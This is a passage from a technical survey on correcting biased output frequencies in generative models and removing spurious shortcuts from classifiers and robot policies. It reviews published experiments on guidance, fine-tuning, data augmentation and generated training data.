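A small λ puts more emphasis on the frequency, and a large λ puts more on staying close to the original model. CGM-reward first estimates α from the original model's samples. It then gives the model a reward of α for each output with the property and penalises divergence from the original. Both algorithms need to calculate the probability of each sample under the model, so they cannot be used with GANs.

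In simulations, Smith and colleagues tried to halve the frequency of a rare kind of output. Both algorithms removed 80% to 90% of the error when the output made up 1% of samples, but only about half when it made up 0.1%. CGM-relax could handle up to 1,000 stated frequencies at once. CGM-reward failed above about 30, because the original samples usually lacked the combinations needed to estimate every α.

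They also tried three practical applications:

- **Protein design.** Two models produced too few proteins containing beta strands, the flat strands found in many natural proteins. CGM-relax made the mix of structures nearly five times closer to natural proteins for Genie2 and about twice as close for ESM3. More of the designs failed a test of whether they were physically plausible. For Genie2, the failure rate was 14%, though adding more noise during sampling to get varied structures raised it to 74%.
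- **Animal pictures.** When asked for wildlife, an image generator drew lions 36% of the time and foxes or wolves less than 7%. An even mix of six animals would have required 30.6% of the images to change species before CGM-relax and 10.1% afterwards. But the FID rose from 15.9 to 21.0, about 8% of the images showed animals that were not wildlife, and some blended several species. CGM-reward hardly changed the mix.
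- **Children's stories.** Only 18% of the stories that Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters, wrote about a lawyer featured a woman. Both algorithms reduced the gender imbalance across the professions used in fine-tuning, with no visible loss of quality in the published examples. Of six other professions, four became more balanced and two became less so.

The last result shows that a model corrected on a short list of prompts can become more biased on prompts that nobody checked.

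### Steering the sampler with reference images

Correction during sampling leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Mahdizadeh Sani, Jamali and colleagues (2026), in *MMD Guidance*, steer a diffusion model towards a small set of unlabelled reference images. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of images through a similarity k:

MMD² = average k within the generated images + average k within the reference images − 2 · average k between the two groups

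With a suitable similarity function, such as the exponential one used to compare robot scenes, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are the same. At each denoising step, the sampler moves every generated image slightly in the direction that reduces MMD². One part of this movement pulls the generated images towards the reference images, and the other pushes the generated images away from each other.

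A simplified example shows why the push matters. Let k be 1 for two images with the same background colour and 0 otherwise, and let half of the reference images be red. If a share r of the generated images is red, then MMD² = 2(r − 0.5)², which is 0.405 at 95% red and zero at 50%. The average similarity between the two groups is 0.5 for any r, so the pull towards the reference images doesn't help balance the colours. The correction comes entirely from the push, which is stronger among the red images when they are overrepresented. In tests with artificial clusters of points and with faces, leaving out the push could make the outputs bunch together instead of covering the whole reference distribution.

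The most direct test of frequencies used eight artificial clusters. The model produced all eight equally often, but the reference set contained only two, one much more common than the other. With guidance, the samples closely matched the reference proportions.

The tests on images mostly concern style and accessories. With 500 reference photographs of people in sunglasses, guidance reduced the distance between generated and reference images from 1,220.5 to 693.0, compared with 747.7 for fine-tuning the model on the same photographs. This distance isn't comparable with the FID scores above because it uses different image features. For photographs of people in reading glasses, guidance reduced the distance from 702.9 to 574.3. Guidance also works with text prompts, where reference images with similar prompts have more influence. On SDXL and PixArt, two large image generators, it added about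 10% to the running time.

Few reference images are needed to match a style. In an experiment with SDXL, 10 images gave about half as much improvement as 200. More are needed to match the proportions of groups in a target domain. If half the people in the domain are women, a random set of 10 people will be split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and guidance towards that set would reproduce the imbalance. With 100 people, an imbalance that large is very unlikely. A larger set doesn't help if the person who collected it favoured one group, and Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues warn that biases in the reference images may carry over. They also found that targets far from the model's training data need stronger guidance and more examples.

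Other methods replace the reference images with descriptions. In *Debias Anything*, d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) describe each group in words, such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses", and set a quota for each. At every step, the sampler assigns each image to the group it already resembles most, as far as the quotas allow, and pushes it towards that group. In their example with faces, this changed the gender balance but also made every face look straight at the camera. They therefore added a second push, towards rarer images, which restored some variety in pose and age.

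### Who chooses the target frequencies

None of these methods can determine what the frequencies should be. Of the 13 earlier methods that d'Audiffret and colleagues compare, 11 accept any proportions the user sets. *FairGen* (2025), which describes one such method, leaves the definition of a fair distribution open because it may depend on how the generator is used.

For some applications, the target is a matter of fact. A hospital that wants artificial X-rays to test its software can use the frequencies among its own patients, and the protein designers had a catalogue of natural structures. For a prompt such as "a lawyer", facts alone don't determine what the generator should show, and there are three main proposals.

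One possible target is to show every group equally often. *LightFair* (2025), which fine-tunes only an image generator's text encoder, uses this target. Equal shares require no statistics and avoid reproducing past exclusion from a profession in images of it. But they depend on how people define the groups, since splitting one of five groups in two raises its combined share from a fifth to a third. They can also misrepresent a profession's current makeup.

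Another proposal is to match real-world statistics. This suits a picture meant to describe the present, but the target depends on the place and the year. In 2024, 41% of lawyers in the United States were women. Raising the share in Gemma 2's stories from 18% to that figure would multiply the odds of a woman by about 3.2, ignoring stories in which the lawyer's gender is unclear. Equal shares, which Smith and colleagues chose, would multiply them by about 4.6. Matching statistics also perpetuates any inequality they record, and there are no statistics to match for a prompt such as "a happy person".

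Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, argue that users should choose the target distribution explicitly so that others can dispute it. In their system, the user can ask for equal shares, statistics for a particular region, or a distribution of their own. A language model looks up the statistics, records its sources and confidence, and writes prompts for each group in the right proportions. If it finds no reliable figures, the system defaults to equal shares of six skin types. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that an explicit target can still be biased, whether a user chooses it or a language model suggests it.

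Declaring a target also lets other people check whether the images meet it. Nizam and Davis do this by summing the squared differences between the target and observed shares, but only for targets stated in terms of skin tone. Official statistics usually report race or ethnicity, which nobody can reliably infer from a generated face.

Such checks need enough images. *EquiSteer* (2026) aimed to show five racial groups equally often, at 20% each. According to human labellers, its correction reduced the share of white people from 66–68% to about 15% in two image generators. Each figure comes from only 50 images, which is too few to show that the method overcorrected. A generator that met the 20% target exactly would often produce as few as seven or eight white people in 50 images, or about 15%.

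## Can augmentation remove shortcuts without data from the target domain?

Augmentation is meant to remove a shortcut without any information about the target domain. People edit the training examples so that the spurious feature varies while the answer stays the same. The feature then stops predicting the answer, so using it no longer reduces the model's training error.

A program can repaint the backgrounds of the coloured digits at random. If it repaints half of the 2,000 images, the alignment rate falls to 50% in that half and stays at 95% in the other, so the rate for the whole set is 72.5%. Repainting every image lowers the rate to 50%, and colour then carries no information about the digit.

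In practice, people often keep the original images and add edited copies. With one randomly repainted copy of each image, colour again predicts the label 72.5% of the time. This falls to 65% with two copies and 57.5% with five, so the shortcut weakens but never disappears. Even one copy reduces colour's contribution to the log-odds from 2.94 to 0.97. A shape cue that is right 90% of the time contributes 2.20, so an ideal classifier would now follow shape instead of colour when the two disagree.

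Importance weighting can only make the same 50 green zeros count more, while full repainting puts about 500 zeros on green. Unlike weighting, repainting also works when the original data contain no exceptions. But it requires knowing that colour is the spurious feature and being able to change it without changing the digit.

### New viewpoints and swapped objects for robots

Changing the camera angle of existing footage is harder than repainting its background, so Xing and colleagues used ZeroNVS, a model that generates a view of a scene from a new angle. In their experiment with a real robot arm, each of two bags had been filmed from only one side. For every image from one camera, they generated the view from the other, then fine-tuned the π₀ policy on the enlarged dataset.

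Success with the cameras swapped rose from 20% to 55%, and the shortcut score, where 1 means complete reliance on the shortcut, fell from 0.6 to 0.15. Real demonstrations with a third object had reached 75% and a score of 0. Each of the two swapped pairings was tried only ten times, so the gap between 55% and 75% is four attempts, which is too few to show that real demonstrations work better. Xing and colleagues needed no recordings of the missing combinations, but they knew which viewpoints to generate, and these matched the two cameras in the test.

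Their second method swaps objects between scenes:

1. Cut the target objects out of the first frame of every episode to build a library.
2. Erase the target from each frame and fill in the background.
3. Paste a different object in the same place.
4. Put the original object back elsewhere as a distraction.

In the real-world test, 20 demonstrations showed a banana, filmed from the left on a yellow tablecloth, and 20 showed a watermelon, filmed from the right on a bare table. At test time, both objects were on the table, and π₀ was asked for the one that had not appeared in that scene during training. Swapping objects lowered π₀'s shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25. In a simulation with 242 successful runs from scenes modelled on the Bridge and RT-1 datasets, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.68.

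Xing and colleagues give no success rates for object swapping because they used a simplified version of the editing. The lower scores therefore don't show that the robot completed more tasks. They haven't tried either method on the full pool of a million episodes, where they expect the amount of computing required and visual errors to be problems.

### How much generated video helps

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how many generated videos to add to a robot's training data. The generator takes the outlines from a real recording, which preserve the motion, and one edited frame, which sets a new background or lighting. It then produces the whole recording in that style for every camera. The robot's recorded movements are still the correct labels for the generated videos.

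They fine-tuned π₀ on 200 real recordings of cloth folding plus different amounts of generated video, and measured the squared error of its predicted movements. Their robustness score rewards a lower error in unfamiliar scenes and penalises a higher one in familiar scenes:

score = 100 × (1 − unfamiliar error / original unfamiliar error) × (original familiar error / familiar error)

"Original" here means without generated videos.

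| Generated videos per real one | Error, familiar scenes | Error, unfamiliar scenes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 | 0.0700 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 56.4 |
| 2 | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0242 | 36.6 |
| 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0015 | 53.9 |
| 5 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 | 41.5 |

One generated video per real one removed almost all of the extra error in unfamiliar scenes, and more than two brought no further benefit. Tong and colleagues treat the drop in score at three generated videos per real one as a critical point where training becomes unstable. A single bad training run could also explain the drop, because the score mostly recovers at four and they give only one figure for each ratio. The rising error in familiar scenes is clearer evidence of harm.

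According to the coloured-digit arithmetic, extra copies should keep weakening the shortcut, so the harm must come from elsewhere, perhaps from flaws in the videos or from the smaller share of real recordings in the data. Tong and colleagues warn that visual errors and implausible motion can create new spurious correlations. Quality did seem to matter. The best scores were 14.8 with simple background replacement, and 35.2 and 22.4 with two other generators.

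They also propose choosing the ratio of generated to real videos before training. Their measure projects the image features onto the direction in which they vary most, then divides the absolute value of the mean by the standard deviation. It selected one generated video per real one, which was close to the best ratio. However, its values were nearly the same for the real data alone (0.142) and for five generated videos per real one (0.145), even though their robustness scores were 0 and 41.5.

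The tests on real robots are more convincing. With the chosen mixture, π₀'s success rate at picking up a toy against unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 5% to 85%, and its success rate at folding clothes rose from 10% to 85%. Diffusion Policy's success rate on the toy task rose from 0% to 85%. Success rates in familiar scenes also rose, by 15 to 30 percentage points, even though the prediction error there had increased. Each rate comes from 20 attempts. The policies used for comparison were trained only on real data, so the results show that the added videos helped, but not that the choice of ratio did.

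### When nobody targets the shortcut

Many common augmentations can be applied without knowing what the shortcut is. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested four in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*: rotating and flipping images; CutOut, which masks part of an image; MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; and CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another.

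The researchers added an artificial shortcut to every training X-ray in one class and to none in the other. The shortcut was either faint noise across the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. In the test images, it was equally common in both classes. The table gives the AUC for detecting a collapsed lung.

| Training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
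| On data without the shortcut | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.752 |
| Standard | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.554 |
| Rotation and flipping | 0.483 | 0.585 | 0.550 |
| CutOut | 0.498 | 0.548 | 0.584 |
| MixUp | 0.509 | 0.539 | 0.550 |
| CutMix | 0.529 | 0.680 | 0.758 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.761 |

When the shortcut was noise, performance stayed near chance with all four augmentations. CutMix worked well against the square, and its label mixing may explain the difference. If 30% of an image comes from a noisy X-ray, the label is also 30% that of the noisy class, so the amount of noise still predicts the label. A small square usually falls wholly inside or wholly outside the patch, so it no longer matches the mixed label. MixUp fades the square in the same proportion as the label, which would explain why it failed on squares too.

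Adding the same noise to random images of both classes should have broken the correlation between noise and class, but this requires someone to notice the noise first. A specialist teacher, which is a network trained on a small set of images without the shortcut, avoids this requirement. A second network, trained on the biased images, learns to match the teacher's predictions at several layers. Matching only the final predictions worked much worse, with an AUC of 0.606 on the noise.

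The comparison favours the teacher because it received a fifth of the original training data in clean form. With only 5%, or 56 skin images in a second set of experiments, it still reduced the bias substantially. The teacher improved less on standard training when the shortcut was less reliable. When the noise matched the class 75% of the time, a model with standard training detected collapsed lungs 45 percentage points more often in bias-aligned cases than in bias-conflicting ones. The gap was 36 points for the teacher.

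Another option is to guess which examples are exceptions to the shortcut. Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, train a first network until it reaches a set accuracy, then treat the examples it gets wrong as these exceptions, which they call bias-conflicting. They blend them with the other examples in proportions chosen to make the blends hard to classify. On images where each class usually had its own type of distortion, the first network's mistakes correlated at about 0.6 with the true exceptions. The method needs no labels for the shortcut, but the data must contain some exceptions.

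### Balancing a dataset with generated images

Image generators can supply the missing combinations. In *AIM-Fair*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise smiles in 20,000 celebrity photographs, 90% of which followed a correlation between smiling and gender. They then fine-tuned it on faces from Stable Diffusion, with equal numbers in each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 71.5% to 82.7%. It reached 84.2% when they updated only the parameters that responded strongly to the balance of the groups and weakly to the difference between real and generated faces. Two methods that give more weight to hard examples reached 74.8% and 77.5%.

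The generator's bias affects these results. Zhao and colleagues first used plain prompts such as "Portrait face photo of a smiling male", which can produce stereotyped faces that vary little in age or hairstyle. A network trained only on such images recognised 43.3% of smiling men in real photographs. With 50 detailed prompts written by GPT-4, including different head positions, the figure was 78.5%. Balancing gender and smiling therefore does not balance other attributes, which still depend on the generator's bias. Using more images than the real dataset contained did not help.

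A generator may also fail to break the correlation. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted Stable Diffusion for waterbirds on land. More than half of the images contained water, even when the prompt explicitly excluded it, so training on them would teach the shortcut again.

Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the generator on the training images. They sorted the photographs in each group, such as blond men, into clusters and trained a separate version of the generator on each cluster. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of generated images from every group and retrained its last layer on the real, biased data. On CelebA, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.1%. Mixing real and generated images instead gave 48.3%, or 46.7% when the groups were made equal in size.

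They attribute the failure to differences between real and generated images. A new shortcut may also contribute to the failure. If most blond men in the mixture are generated and most other men are real, traces left by the generator predict blond hair among men.

### Augmentation or recalibration?

Augmentation and recalibration fix different parts of the problem, and last-layer retraining falls between them.

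| | Recalibration by group | Last-layer retraining | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The spurious feature of each new case | The spurious feature of each held-out case | Which feature is spurious, and how to change it safely |
| Target data needed | The target rates, or unlabelled cases to estimate them | A small set with enough exceptions | None, if the edits are realistic |
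| What changes | The scores | The weight of each feature | The features the network learns |

Augmentation can also discard a useful clue. A model trained on X-rays with chest drains added and removed at random would ignore drains even in a hospital where they accompany collapsed lungs. A recalibrated model could still use them.

Basu and colleagues' results suggest that augmentation changes what a network learns. They refitted the last layer to real images, 99.9% of which were bias-aligned, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 84.2%. If the earlier layers had provided a strong signal about the background, the refitted layer could have used it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since this layer started from balanced weights and may not have changed much. In AIM-Fair, retraining only the last layer on generated faces reached 77.4%, compared with 82.7% for retraining the whole network,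 which also suggests that part of the correction occurs in earlier layers.

No published study seems to test both augmentation and score recalibration on the same data. Boland and colleagues used chest X-rays from CheXpert, as did Kina and Petersen, but the two studies used different shortcuts, so their results aren't comparable. Three studies do compare augmentation with last-layer retraining.

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) takes the most direct approach. People marked the birds in 287 Waterbirds images, enough to train a network to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest. The method then cuts out the birds, fills the gaps they leave, and pastes birds onto the backgrounds at random. With the original training data, last-layer retraining had a worst-group accuracy of 90.7%, and background swapping scored more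 than two points higher. When the training data had no birds on atypical backgrounds, last-layer retraining fell to 15.1%, below the 33.4% of standard training, while background swapping scored 92.2%. Generic mixing and colour changes scored 15.9%.

The network had probably learned to recognise the birds, as Kirichenko and colleagues' network did without exceptions. But without exceptions in the training data, nothing would make a new last layer rely on the bird rather than the background. The size of the advantage may not carry over to ordinary photographs, because the Waterbirds test images were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, and swapping repeats that procedure.

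Basu and colleagues found the same pattern with generated images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original datasets and on versions that are 99.9% bias-aligned. The last-layer retraining method is a variant called SELF, and UTKFace is a face dataset in which age predicts gender.

| Dataset | Original: last-layer retraining | Original: generated images | 99.9%: last-layer retraining | 99.9%: generated images |
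|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.0% | 88.1% | 25.5% | 84.2% |
| CelebA | 83.9% | 84.1% | 45.6% | 81.8% |
| UTKFace | 65.9% | 76.0% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

For the 99.9% versions, generators trained on the common groups had to create the rare ones. For example, a generator trained on boys had to create girls. Some of the images meant to show girls showed boys, and others looked nothing like the dataset's photographs. Unmodified Stable Diffusion did better on UTKFace, at 67.8%.

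Augmentation and last-layer retraining give closer results when exceptions are available. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generated four new backgrounds for each training image and first trained the network to represent the same object similarly on all of them. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, against 92.3% for last-layer retraining. The results were also close on NICO++, another test with varied backgrounds (87.4% and 87.3%), but augmentation did better on a third, MetaShift (81.7% and 72.8%). Their method used group labels for the training data, which last-layer retraining does not need. Without the extra training objective, the generated images gave only 89.6% on Waterbirds, so generating new images may not be worthwhile when a balanced held-out set already exists.
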